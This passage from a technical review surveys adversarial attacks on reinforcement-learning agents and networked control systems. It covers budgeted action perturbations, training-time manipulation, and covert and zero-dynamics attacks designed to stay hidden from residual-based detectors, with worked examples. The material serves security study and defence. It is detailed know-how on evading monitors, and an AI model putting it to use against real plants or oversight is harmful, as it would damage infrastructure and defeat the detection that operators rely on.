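In McMahan and colleagues' construction, the permitted replacements can't depend on what the attacker did at earlier steps. A window budget breaks this rule. The machine may be in the same state s with the same command a on two occasions, but if the attacker has no budget left on one of them, the permitted replacements differ, so the pair (s, a) is no longer enough to predict what the attacker can achieve.

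The remedy is to add the remaining budget β to the attacker's state, making it (s, a, β). A perturbation of size d then changes the machine's next state and reduces β to β − d. If the window has a fixed end, the attacker must also track the number of steps left. With the budget rounded to 11 levels and a window of 10 steps, the 500 pairs become 55,000 combinations, which a computer can still handle easily. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) uses the same method for agents with a spending limit, in a setting without an attacker.

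*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to observation attacks by several attackers on several agents. When each attacker has one budget for the whole game, the state includes the unspent amounts. When the budget refills at every step, as it might for a device that harvests energy but has a small battery, attackers can't save, so the state omits those amounts. In a five-step game with two attackers and two victims, the optimal attack cut the victims' reward to about 51% of normal with whole-game budgets and 28% with refilled ones. The two experiments used different costs, so they don't show which kind of budget is more dangerous. But planning clearly helped in both, since the victims earned only 61% (whole-game) and 52% (refilled) of what they earned when the attackers spent their budgets at random.

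A two-step example shows why an attacker can gain from a window budget. Suppose the attacker has one unit of perturbation in total, and perturbation reduces the agent's total reward by 1 per unit at the first step and 3 per unit at the second. Splitting the unit evenly reduces the reward by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, while using it all at the second step reduces the reward by 3. A myopic attacker who uses it all at the first step reduces the reward by only 1. A per-step budget of 0.5 would have forced the even split, so a window budget helps an attacker who plans ahead but can make a myopic attacker less effective.

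The best division also depends on how perturbations count toward the budget. Lee and colleagues' general formula allows a norm across time steps as well as within each step. If the limit applies to the sum of squares, so that d₁² + d₂² ≤ 1, the attacker does best with about 0.32 now and 0.95 later, which reduces the agent's total reward by 3.16. Large perturbations use disproportionately more of the budget under this rule, so the attacker does better by using a little early. Lee and colleagues' algorithm first projects the planned perturbations onto the budget, then subtracts the size of each one from what remains. This is stricter than the sum-of-squares rule requires. After a perturbation of 0.6, subtraction leaves 0.4 from a budget of 1, although the rule would allow a further perturbation of 0.8.

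Whether the attacker should wait depends on its goal. Take the cart from the first section with the policy a = −0.5x, which halves the cart's error at each step, and give the attacker one unit to use over ten steps. If the attacker wants the cart as far out as possible at the end, it should use the whole unit on the last step, which leaves the cart at 1. An even split leaves it at 0.2, and a single push at the start leaves it at 0.002, because the cart has had nine steps to recover. But if the attacker wants the largest total displacement over the ten steps, the early push is best, because it gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or about 2, compared with 1 for the late push.

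### Attacks on a lava grid

McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the goal in the bottom-right corner. It earns 1 for entering the goal and 1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best score is 3, which the optimal policy achieves when there is no attack.

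The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, near the top-right and bottom-left corners, but has complete freedom there. Since the optimal policy's path runs through the top-right region, all three attacks stopped the agent from reaching the goal:

| Attack | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| State attack | 0 |
| Observation attack | −100 |
| Action attack | −160 |
| Strongest attack, against the optimal defence | 3 |

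The state attack, which can move the agent to another cell, did the least damage, although it looks the most powerful. McMahan and colleagues explain that an agent moved into lava immediately walks out. The action attack could send the agent back in, and the agent's score under that attack equals eight lava penalties.

An action attack without limits can always do at least as much damage as an observation attack in the same states. A false observation can only make the agent choose an action that its policy takes in some other state, and an action attacker could command that action directly. When both attackers have small budgets, the observation attack can do more damage, because a tiny change to an observation may switch the network's output from full left to full right, while the action attacker can change the command only slightly.

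The optimal defence is a different route that passes between the two unmonitored regions. It scores 3 because this grid happens to contain an equally short safe route. A detour of two extra moves would have cut the score to 1. The defence also requires places where the attacker cannot act. An intruder in a drone's software can alter its commands wherever it flies, so the drone has no safe route. McMahan and colleagues accept that their defence may be of little use against too powerful an attacker, and say that the victim must then get better at detecting attacks.

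### Why false observations make defence harder

The best defence is the policy that does best against an attacker who knows it and responds as harmfully as possible. McMahan and colleagues show that, for action attacks, finding this policy takes polynomial time if the agent always sees the true state, the task has a fixed number of steps and the attacker doesn't falsify observations. If the attacker also falsifies rewards, the number of possible rewards must be finite. A similar result holds for tasks without a fixed end if the attacker's only aim is to reduce the agent's reward.

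The method starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state, the agent considers every command, finds the worst replacement that the attacker could make for it, and picks the command whose worst case is best:

V(s) = maxₐ min E[ r(s, a†) + V(s′) ]

where the minimum is over the permitted replacements a† for a, and V(s′) is the value already computed for the following step.

Suppose, for instance, that the agent can go left, straight or right, worth 6, 10 and −50 points, and that the attacker can shift a command by one place. Going straight is worth the most if nobody attacks, but the attacker can change it to right, which gives −50. If the agent goes left, the attacker can only leave the command alone or change it to straight, so the agent gets at least 6. The robust choice is therefore left, which gives up 4 points when nobody attacks. If the attacker could replace any command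 with any other, all three choices would have a worst case of −50, so comparing worst cases would not help the agent choose.

This calculation can be done one state at a time because the agent knows which state it is in. Once the attacker can falsify observations, several true states may produce the same observation, and the agent has to choose one action for all of them. The best action depends on how likely each of these states is, which depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the calculation can no longer be done separately for each state.

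McMahan and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from the problem of finding a good policy for an agent that sees its environment only partially, which is known to be hard. For any such environment, they construct an attacker whose only permitted false observation in each state is the partial reading that the agent would have received anyway. A method for finding the best defence against this attacker would also solve the original problem. Even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find, and so is the best policy that ignores past observations.

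The attacker doesn't have this difficulty, because it sees the true state and the victim's policy is fixed. Computing the best attack takes polynomial time, even when the attack includes false observations.

The condition that the agent sees the true state may be the hardest for an engineer to meet, because a robot with noisy or incomplete sensors faces the difficult version of the problem even without an attacker. The tractable result also covers only finite tables of states and actions, so it doesn't give a practical way to compute the best defence for a deep network. Tessler and colleagues trained deep networks against PR-MDP and NR-MDP adversaries, but they call their method a heuristic because its convergence proof doesn't carry over to networks.

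### Altering actions during training

The number of altered steps is a natural budget when the victim is still learning, because the attacker hopes to interfere less and less as the agent adopts the wrong policy. Liu and Lai study an attacker that wants the agent to learn a target policy. They measure the attack's cost, the number of altered steps, and its loss, the number of steps at which the agent doesn't choose the target action.

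One obvious method is to swap actions. When the agent picks the best action, the attacker substitutes the target action, and when the agent picks the target action, the attacker substitutes the best one. The agent learns to prefer the target policy because choosing it brings the rewards of the optimal one. But the attacker has to keep swapping at almost every step, and the agent's reward doesn't fall.

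Liu and Lai's better method leaves the target action unchanged and replaces any other action the agent chooses with the most harmful one available. The agent learns to follow the target policy because every other choice turns out badly, so the attacker intervenes less often as the agent explores less.

How much the attacker has to do depends on the agent's regret, R, which is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Every time the agent departs from the target policy, it loses an expected reward of at least Δ, the smallest gap in any state between following the target policy and taking the worst action first. Since its total loss is at most R, it can depart only about R/Δ times, so

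expected cost ≤ R / Δ

If the regret over ten million steps is at most 10,000 and Δ is 0.5, the attacker alters at most 20,000 steps on average, or 0.2% of them. A good learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so this share shrinks as training continues. An algorithm that learns quickly has lower regret, so the attacker can corrupt it by altering fewer steps.

The method fails if the target action is the worst one in any state, because the attacker can only substitute existing actions, and none of them can make the alternatives look worse than the target. An attacker could therefore teach the agent a poor policy, but not the worst possible one.

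Liu and Lai call this a white-box attack because the attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. The agent's network and learning algorithm can remain secret, so the term has a different meaning here from the one in Lee and colleagues' threat model. Their black-box attacker doesn't know the environment either, and has to discover the worst actions by watching what happens. With H steps per episode, it tries a suspected worst action in one out of H of the cases where the agent strays, and otherwise substitutes the target action to learn what that is worth. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the cost is at most

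H(R + 2H²√(R ln(1/p))) / Δ + 307·SAH⁴ ln(2SAT/p) / Δ²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and R now measures the agent against the best policy for each episode separately. The second term is the price of finding the worst actions. It grows only with the logarithm of T, but the constants are huge. Liu and Lai ran a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and 10 billion steps in all. The rewards they used keep Δ at or below 0.6, which makes the second term more than 11 billion, so the formula permits the attacker to alter every step. In the simulation itself, the cost grew only logarithmically and nearly matched that of a comparable white-box attack.

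Liu and Lai's results need finite lists of states and actions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to continuous commands such as steering angles. An agent will hardly ever choose exactly the target angle, so the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of it and replaces the rest. For an attacker who knows the environment, the cost is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

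(R + 2H²√(R ln(1/p))) / Δ

which has the same form as a bound that Liu and Lai prove for their white-box attack. The black-box attacker divides the states into M regions and searches for the worst action with a tree that repeatedly splits the range of actions in half, going deepest where the results look worst. Over K episodes, the cost is of the order of

R + MH³Kᴱ ln(MT)

where E is between 0 and 1 and depends on how quickly the splitting narrows the range. In their two main experiments E works out at 1/3 and 1/2, so that a million episodes would contribute a factor of 100 or 1,000. The number of regions is a more serious obstacle. They used 81 for a vehicle moving in two dimensions, which corresponds to nine divisions along each axis. The same nine divisions in five dimensions would give 59,049.

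Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on agents trained with common deep learning algorithms, and measured how often the trained policy chose an action within the accepted distance of the target. In a simple task with a slider on a rail, the black-box attack achieved more than 98% against both PPO and DDPG. With the vehicle, it reached about 99% against TD3, but only 73% against DDPG after 700,000 steps and 71% after 800,000. The bounds assume that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even while the attacker changes how the environment responds. Luo and colleagues suggest that TD3 handles such changes better than DDPG, which would make it a better learner but also easier to corrupt.

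## Control theory: what an attacker must know to stay undetected

Control engineers studied attacks on actuators years before reinforcement learning researchers did. They work on power grids, water systems and factories, where a controller sends commands to distant pumps or valves over a network and receives sensor readings. An intruder often wants to avoid setting off an alarm, so engineers asked early on how much harm an attack can do without leaving a trace in the readings.

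### Three resources

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by three resources. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant (the machine or process under control), the controller and the alarm system. Disclosure is the ability to read commands and sensor data, and disruption is the ability to alter or block them.

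Lee and colleagues give their attacker three capabilities, which cover only part of this scheme. Access to the action stream counts as disruption, but only of commands. The training environment gives the attacker model knowledge of the plant, and the network's weights give model knowledge of the controller. Lee and colleagues don't list disclosure. They also leave out the alarm system, because the victim doesn't have one.

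| Attack | Knows in advance | Reads | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nothing | Nothing | Blocks commands or readings |
| Replay | Nothing about the plant, if it replays every reading | Normal readings, to record them | Readings, while someone interferes with the plant |
| Bias injection | How a constant bias eventually affects the plant and the detector | Nothing | Commands, readings or both |
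| Zero-dynamics | The plant, exactly | Nothing | Commands |
| Covert | The plant | Commands and readings | Commands and readings |
| Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack | The plant, as a simulator, and the policy | The current state | Commands |

The zero-dynamics attack and the covert attack are the two that can stay perfectly hidden. Both require an accurate model of the plant, but neither requires the policy's weights.

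### Comparing readings with a prediction

The detector that Teixeira and colleagues use predicts the next sensor reading from the controller's commands and a model of the plant. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, and a large residual sets off the alarm. Noise makes the residual fluctuate even without an attack, so engineers set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept.

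A small invented machine shows how this works. A motor moves a platform through a spring. A sensor reads the platform's position, p, but nothing measures the tension in the spring, h. Both are 0 at rest. If v is the command that reaches the motor, the next values are

pₖ₊₁ = 0.5pₖ − hₖ + vₖ

hₖ₊₁ = 0.5hₖ + vₖ

where k counts the time steps. The alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.05 in either direction.

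Now an attacker adds a constant push of 0.1 to every command. The detector receives only the command the policy sent, so its prediction leaves out the push. After one step, the platform is 0.1 away from the predicted position and the alarm sounds. If the attack continues, the residual settles at −0.2.

The machine is linear, so the effects of two inputs add up. The effect of the policy's commands therefore appears in both the reading and the prediction, and cancels out. The residual contains only the effect of the push, whether the policy is a simple formula or a neural network.

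To detect an attack on the plant's state, a detector needs a model of how that state changes over time. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows that a monitor can't detect any such attack if it only checks whether sensor readings taken at the same moment are consistent. An altered command moves the real machine, and the sensors measure that movement correctly, so their readings still agree with each other.

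### Zero-dynamics attacks

The attacker can avoid the alarm by making each push equal to the current tension, δ = h. In the first equation, the push then cancels the tension and the position stays at 0. In the second, the tension becomes 0.5h + h = 1.5h, so it grows by half at every step. The policy still observes 0, so it does not respond to the growing tension.

The attacker can calculate the tension from the equations, so doesn't need to measure it. If the machine starts at rest, a fixed sequence of pushes works: 0.01, 0.015, 0.0225 and so on. The pushes cause an initial residual of 0.01, which soon fades, while the tension passes 1 after 12 steps and 33 after 20.

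The exact growth rate matters. An attacker who thinks the rate is 1.4 when it is 1.5 also goes unnoticed at first, but the error grows with the pushes and sets off the alarm at step 12. The table leaves out the policy's own reactions.

| Pushes | Residual after 1 step | Residual after 12 steps | Tension after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.10 (alarm) | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Growing by a factor of 1.5 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 1.30 |
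| Growing by a factor of 1.4 | 0.01 | −0.07 (alarm) | 0.63 |

For a general linear plant, engineers write xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bvₖ for the state and yₖ = Cxₖ for the readings, where A, B and C are matrices. The attacker looks for a number ν, a state x₀ and a push g that satisfy

(νI − A)x₀ − Bg = 0 and Cx₀ = 0

where I is the identity matrix. The second equation says that the sensors can't see the state x₀. The first says that pushing by g turns x₀ into νx₀, which the sensors can't see either. The attacker then sends gνᵏ at step k. The number ν is called a zero of the plant, and it is 1.5 for the platform. If ν lies between −1 and 1, the pushes die away and do little harm. Otherwise they grow, and so does the hidden part of the state. Engineers can calculate the zeros in advance, and on the platform a tension sensor would make this attack visible.

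Teixeira and colleagues tried the attack on a laboratory system with four water tanks, two pumps and a controller on a wireless network. The attack began at about 30 seconds and had emptied one tank by about 55 seconds, while the residual was still below the threshold. Shortly afterwards, one pump reached its limit, so the attacker's changes to the pump signals no longer had the planned effect and the alarm sounded. Real tanks are not exactly linear, so the experiment shows that a linear model can be accurate enough for an attacker to do damage before being detected.

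Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a more general result for linear plants. An attack is undetectable if and only if the machine could have started in some state that would produce the same readings without an attack. No detector that relies on the readings can then tell the two cases apart. They also show that a secret test signal doesn't help against such an attack, because the signal's effect adds to the readings in both cases. But test signals can expose a replay attack, since recorded readings don't respond to them.

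These attacks work only if they can affect something the sensors don't measure. The lunar lander's agent reads the craft's position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, so an attack that leaves all these readings unchanged also leaves the flight unchanged. Many robots have less complete sensors. Even a robot that measures its whole state may have two motors that can push against each other, and an attacker could use them to waste energy and wear out parts without moving anything.

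### Covert attacks

An attacker who can also falsify the readings doesn't need a gap in the sensors. Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, gives the attacker a model of the plant that runs alongside the real one. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a push to the command, calculates the push's effect with the model and subtracts that effect from the sensor reading. If P stands for the plant's response to its inputs, M for the attacker's model of that response and u for the controller's command, the controller receives

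P(u + δ) − Mδ = Pu + (P − M)δ

apart from noise and disturbances. If the model is exact, M equals P and the last term vanishes, so the reading is what it would have been without an attack.

On the platform, a constant push of 0.1 eventually moves the position by −0.2. The attacker hides this by adding 0.2 to the reading, and can keep the platform in the wrong place indefinitely. If the attacker's model is 10% off and predicts −0.18, the attacker adds only 0.18, which leaves a residual of −0.02, too small to set off the alarm. A covert attack can therefore go undetected even if the model is somewhat wrong, as long as the push is small enough.

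Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 0.1 metres while the controller's reading stayed at the target level. The largest disturbance in the readings was 0.03 metres, in the second canal, and lasted ten minutes. Smith judged that ordinary noise and small changes in flow would hide it.

Teixeira and colleagues say that a covert attack needs full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. Smith's derivation shows that knowledge of the plant is enough, because his equation holds for any command u. He states that the result also holds for nonlinear controllers, so using a neural network as the controller offers no protection if the plant is linear.

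The attacker may not need to reach every channel either. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates a covert attack on a linear model of a fighter aircraft through one command channel and one sensor channel. The readings stay close to zero while the aircraft becomes unstable.

An attacker who can read both the commands and the sensor readings on a control system's network for long enough may be able to learn the system's model without breaking into the developer's computers. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (de Sá, Carmo and Machado, 2016) proposes recording this traffic, then adjusting a linear model until its output matches the recorded output. The same method can recover the controller.

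### Budget size and detectability

Lee and colleagues suggest that the per-step budget b may represent how hard an attack is to notice. On the platform, pushes of at most b can move the residual by at most 4b. If b is 0.0125, no sequence of pushes can set off the alarm, so an attacker can stay undetected without knowing anything about the machine. But these pushes can't raise the tension above 0.025. The attacker who knows the equations raises it to 1.3 in 12 steps without setting off the alarm, using pushes of up to 0.86.

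A norm bound can therefore guarantee stealth, but choosing one that does requires knowing how strongly the plant responds and where the alarm threshold lies. The factor of 4 is specific to this machine. A larger bound allows both hidden and obvious attacks. At b = 0.1, the constant push sets off the alarm immediately, while the growing pushes stay hidden until they reach the bound. They then can't keep up with the tension, and the alarm sounds at step 8, much as it did on the water tanks when the pump reached its limit. The bound limits how long this attack can last and how much harm it does, but doesn't measure how visible it is.

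An attacker can choose a bias injection attack based on the detector rather than a norm. Teixeira and colleagues calculated the constant bias that would do the most harm while keeping the residual within the permitted range, and introduced it slowly on one pump command and one sensor. A tank overflowed after about 155 seconds. They then removed the bias, and the system returned to normal without an alarm. Unlike the zero-dynamics attack, this attack requires knowing how the controller and detector respond to a bias in the long run.

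Some work on learned agents also treats the size of an attack separately from how easily it is detected. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes observation attacks that can remain statistically undetectable even when large changes are allowed. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures the stealth of attacks on teams of agents by the size of the change to an observation and by how well a detector spots abnormal actions. One of the attacks it compares replaces actions directly, so only the second measure applies to it.

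### Nonlinear plants and learned policies

The zero-dynamics and covert results above depend much more on the plant being linear than on the attacker knowing the controller. In a nonlinear plant, the effect of a change to the input depends on what the plant is already doing. Suppose a vehicle's speed settles at the square root of its thrust. Raising the thrust from 4 to 5 adds about 0.24 to the speed, but raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. An attacker who wants to subtract this effect from the speed reading must know the current thrust as well as the equations.

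*Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) extends the covert attack to nonlinear plants, assuming the attacker has a good nonlinear model and access to the signals. In *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) instead let the attacker leave a small trace, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how easily a statistical test can tell attacked behaviour from normal behaviour. They use simulation to find the worst attack, with a simple wheeled vehicle and a car's cruise control as examples. They also compute a controller that counters the attack, but it isn't a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning.

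*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) covers neural-network controllers and gives conditions under which an attacker can drive a nonlinear plant off course while evading any detector. But the attacker falsifies the controller's perceptual inputs and does not tamper with its commands.

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for altered commands to stay undetected. It applies to any fixed policy, learned or not, with finitely many states and actions. The controller sees every state but learns its average reward only at the end. The attacker knows the policy, the plant and the current state. Over unlimited time, the attack is perfectly hidden if and only if it leaves the probabilities of moving between states unchanged.

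For instance, a machine may have three commands that lead to a "good" next state with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and otherwise to a "bad" one. The policy always picks the second command, which earns 5 points, while the first and third earn 2 and 0. An attacker who replaces it with one of the other two, chosen by a coin toss, keeps the probability of a good state at 0.5 but cuts the average reward to 1. If the policy had always picked the first command, no mixture of the other two could have matched its probability of 0.9. The size of the change to the command doesn't matter in either case.

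The test eventually detects any other attack, but this may take a long time. If the attack changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 in every state, the chance of missing it halves about every 34 steps at best. If it changes the probability only to 0.51, halving takes about 3,500 steps, which may be longer than the attacker needs. The test also uses only the states. When a policy chooses actions at random, a controller that records its own commands can check each result against the command it sent, and may detect attacks that this test misses.

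*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) considers an agent that has learned a Q-function but has no model of the plant. The attacker learns how the system behaves by watching it, then steers it while feeding the agent false states. This is close to a covert attack, except that both the attacker and the agent have to learn.

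Their detector uses the Q-function in place of a model. If the learned values are accurate, Q(s, a) should on average equal the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The detector averages the difference separately for each state and action, and sounds the alarm if any average is too large. With errors of at most ε in the learned Q-values, normal operation can produce an average difference of up to (1 + γ)ε. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the detector can guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms, given enough data, if and only if

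Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

where Φ is the smallest error, over all states and actions, that the attacker's imperfect model causes in the expected value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, Φ must exceed 1.9. An attacker who has learned the plant better makes Φ smaller, and an agent that has learned better makes ε smaller, so detection depends on which of them knows more. Because Φ is a minimum, an attacker who models even one state and action perfectly removes the guarantee, although the detector may still notice errors elsewhere.

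The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and doesn't extend to a deep network that sends continuous commands to a drone. The detector also needs rewards and Q-values while the machine is running, so the developer of an agent without a Q-function would have to train and install one.

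## Simulation experiments with full knowledge of the agent

Lee and colleagues call their two white-box attacks Myopic Action Space (MAS) and Look-ahead Action Space (LAS). MAS plans only for the current step, while LAS uses a simulator to look ahead over a window of steps and divides a budget among them. LAS therefore also has more freedom to concentrate its budget, which makes it harder to tell from a comparison of the two how much the simulator itself helps an attacker.

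### What each attack minimises

At step t, the MAS attacker looks for the perturbation δₜ that minimises

R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ), with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b

where R is the reward and the sum covers all later steps j. The attacker plans as if nobody will alter the later commands, and then solves the same problem afresh at the next step.

The LAS attacker chooses perturbations for a whole window of H steps and minimises

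Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ + δⱼ) + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ B

where the first sum covers the window, the second covers everything after it, and Δ is the list of all the perturbations in the window. Its norm works in two stages. The first measures the size of each step's perturbation across the commands, and the second measures the resulting list of sizes across time. Each stage can use the ℓ1 norm (the sum) or the ℓ2 norm (the straight-line distance).

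### One step of the myopic attack

Both attacks replace R with the surrogate, which is the Q-value of the command or, for a PPO agent, the probability density that the policy assigns to the command.

MAS starts by reading the state and the nominal command and computing the gradient of the surrogate, which requires the network's weights. Suppose that the surrogate rises by 0.4 for each unit added to the lander's main-engine command, and by 0.3 for each unit added to the side-engine command. The attacker moves the command downhill:

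â = a − η∇R

With a step size η of 3, the two commands change by −1.2 and −0.9. MAS keeps the size of the gradient, unlike the fast gradient sign method, so a steep surrogate produces a large proposed change.

The attacker then shrinks the proposal to fit the budget. Its ℓ2 norm is 1.5, so if b = 0.6, the ℓ2 projection multiplies both changes by 0.4, giving −0.48 and −0.36. The ℓ1 projection instead reduces the size of each change by the same amount, here 0.75, so that the sizes add up to 0.6. This leaves −0.45 and −0.15, so most of the attack falls on the main engine. Finally, the attacker adds the result to the nominal command, which is the only step that requires write access to the action stream.

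The attacker can also take several gradient steps before projecting. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, the attacker repeats the step until the command stops changing.

### One step of the look-ahead attack

LAS also needs a copy of the agent and a copy of its environment. At every real time step, the attacker does the following:

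1. Bring the simulated environment to the same state as the real one. This takes the simulator, its random seed and a record of every command so far.
2. Let the copied agent choose its command in the simulated state, which takes the weights.
3. Compute a proposed perturbation from the surrogate's gradient, as in MAS, and store it.
4. Advance the simulator by one step using the agent's unaltered command, and return to step 2 until the window ends.
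5. List the sizes of the stored perturbations, project the list onto the window budget B, and shrink each perturbation to its share. This is arithmetic and takes no access at all.
6. Add the first perturbation, and only the first, to the real command. This takes write access.
7. Subtract its size from B, shorten the window by one step, and begin again at the next time step. When the window runs out, the budget and the window return to full size.

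The division in step 5 is what sets LAS apart. Suppose that the window has five steps, B = 3, and the proposed perturbations have sizes 2.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 3.9. The ℓ1 projection takes 0.2 off each:

| Step in the window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed size | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| LAS share, ℓ1 across time | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
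| MAS limit, b = B/H | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

MAS has the same total budget but can use at most 0.6 at any step. With these proposals it would use 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, leaving a third of its budget unused.

The ℓ2 projection does not change the same proposals, because their ℓ2 norm is 2.35, which is within the budget of 3. The attacker therefore applies 2.0 at the first step, which leaves a budget of 1.0. If the proposals stay the same, the perturbations at the next steps are about 0.9, 0.1 and almost zero. Subtracting what has been applied from the budget keeps the comparison with MAS fair in one respect, since neither attack can apply more than 3 units in a window.

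### The experiments

Lee and colleagues attacked PPO agents and double DQN agents. Double DQN learns Q-values for a fixed list of actions, and they adapted it to continuous commands. They ran both kinds of agent on Lunar Lander and on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with four motorised joints. They also ran PPO agents on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker, three simulated running robots.

Each condition on Lunar Lander had ten episodes, with B set to 3, 4 or 5 and H to 5 or 10. The MAS attacker's limit at each step was b = B/H. A baseline attack added a random perturbation within the same limit.

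With a budget of B = 3 over H = 5 steps, only LAS hurt the PPO lander. At B = 5, MAS also had a visible effect, but LAS cut the agent's reward severely. Spreading the same budget over ten steps instead of five generally weakened the attacks.

The order was similar elsewhere, although the gaps varied:

- On Bipedal Walker, MAS sometimes worked against the PPO agent as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the robot is more sensitive because it has more joints and their movements depend on each other.
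- Half-Cheetah was fragile. MAS lowered its whole range of rewards even at B = 2.
- On Hopper and Walker, MAS made the rewards more variable, and some episodes escaped almost unharmed. Walker was the most robust of the three running robots.
- Both attacks did more damage to the double-DQN agents than to the PPO agents. Lee and colleagues conjecture that PPO agents cope better because they train with some randomness in their actions.

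It is less clear how the advantage of LAS over MAS depends on the budget. The paper reports that LAS pulls further ahead on the PPO lander as B rises from 3 to 5, but also that its advantage shrinks at high budgets, when both attacks do nearly as much damage as they can. In a separate test with H = 5, the gap stopped growing after B = 3 when the attack used the ℓ1 norm across the two engines, but kept growing when it used ℓ2. On average, LAS did at least as well as MAS in all of these tests.

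The results are box plots of ten episodes, which are enough to show a large difference but not to rank attacks with similar effects. For MAS on a PPO lander, Tan and colleagues score an episode between 2.5 and 3.0 when the craft lands and shuts off its engine, between 1.0 and 2.5 when it lands but keeps firing, and below 1.0 when it crashes or leaves the screen. With b = 1, MAS lowered the mean score from 2.21 to 0.74 with the ℓ1 norm and to 0.60 with ℓ2. In many of the attacked episodes, the craft landed but kept firing its engine, scoring between 1.0 and 1.5.

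Reward can be a poor measure of how badly a flight went. The attacks made the PPO lander hover and the double-DQN lander crash immediately. In the environment's source code, Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, a crash subtracts 100 points and ends the episode, while running the main engine at full power subtracts 0.3 points per step. Hovering at full power for 500 steps would therefore lose 150 points, more than a crash.

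### How large the budgets are

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the task, gives both engine commands a range from −1 to 1, which is 2 units wide. The budgets in the experiments are a large part of that range:

| B | MAS limit at H = 5 | Share of one engine's range | MAS limit at H = 10 | Share of one engine's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.3 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.4 | 20% |
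| 5 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 25% |

LAS can change the action much more at a single step. Moving both engines from one end of their range to the other is a change of ℓ2 size 2.83, so an attacker with B = 3 can substitute any command at one step in every window. Such a change is hard to call a small perturbation, though making it at one step in five or ten still gives the attacker less than full control.

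The engines also have thresholds, which favour an attacker who can save perturbation budget for later steps. The main engine is off for any command below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power above it. The side engines stay off for commands between −0.5 and 0.5. If the agent holds the main engine off with a command of −0.8, a perturbation of 0.6 leaves it off, while one of 0.9 turns it on at 55% power. With H = 10 and B = 3 or 4, MAS can't fire a side engine that the agent has set to 0 at any step, but LAS can save its budget and use enough of it at one step to fire the engine.

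This probably explains part of the result at low budgets. It also shows a gap in the experimental design, because LAS differs from MAS both in having a simulator and in being able to spend its budget unevenly. An attacker without a simulator would also cross the thresholds if it spent the whole budget at the first step of every window. The comparison includes no such attacker, so it can't show how much of the extra damage came from looking ahead.

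### What the forecast leaves out

In step 4 of LAS, the simulator moves forward with the agent's unaltered actions. The attacker therefore forecasts where the craft would go without an attack, and computes the later perturbations for states the craft may never reach. The formal statement of the problem also computes each next state from the agent's unaltered action.

The overcorrecting cart from the first section shows what this can miss. If the cart starts at 0, the forecast keeps it at 0 for the whole window, so the plan leaves out the swings that the first push will set off. Replanning repairs some of the damage, because each new forecast starts from where the attack has actually put the cart. But the attacker never chooses a push because of what it will make possible later. LAS looks ahead only to decide when to use the budget, by comparing how steep the surrogate is at each forecast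 state. The optimal attack of McMahan and colleagues instead evaluates each change together with all the later changes it makes possible.

The forecast is also very short. The lander's simulator advances 50 steps per simulated second, so a five-step window covers 0.1 seconds and a ten-step window 0.2 seconds, much less time than the lander takes to fall and land. Any information about what happens after the window has to come from the surrogate.

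### What the surrogate measures

A Q-function estimates long-run reward, so lowering it is a sensible aim. The probability density of a PPO policy is a weaker guide. For one command, the policy is typically a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ and spread σ, and the slope of its density p at a command a is

∇p(a) = −((a − μ) / σ²) · p(a)

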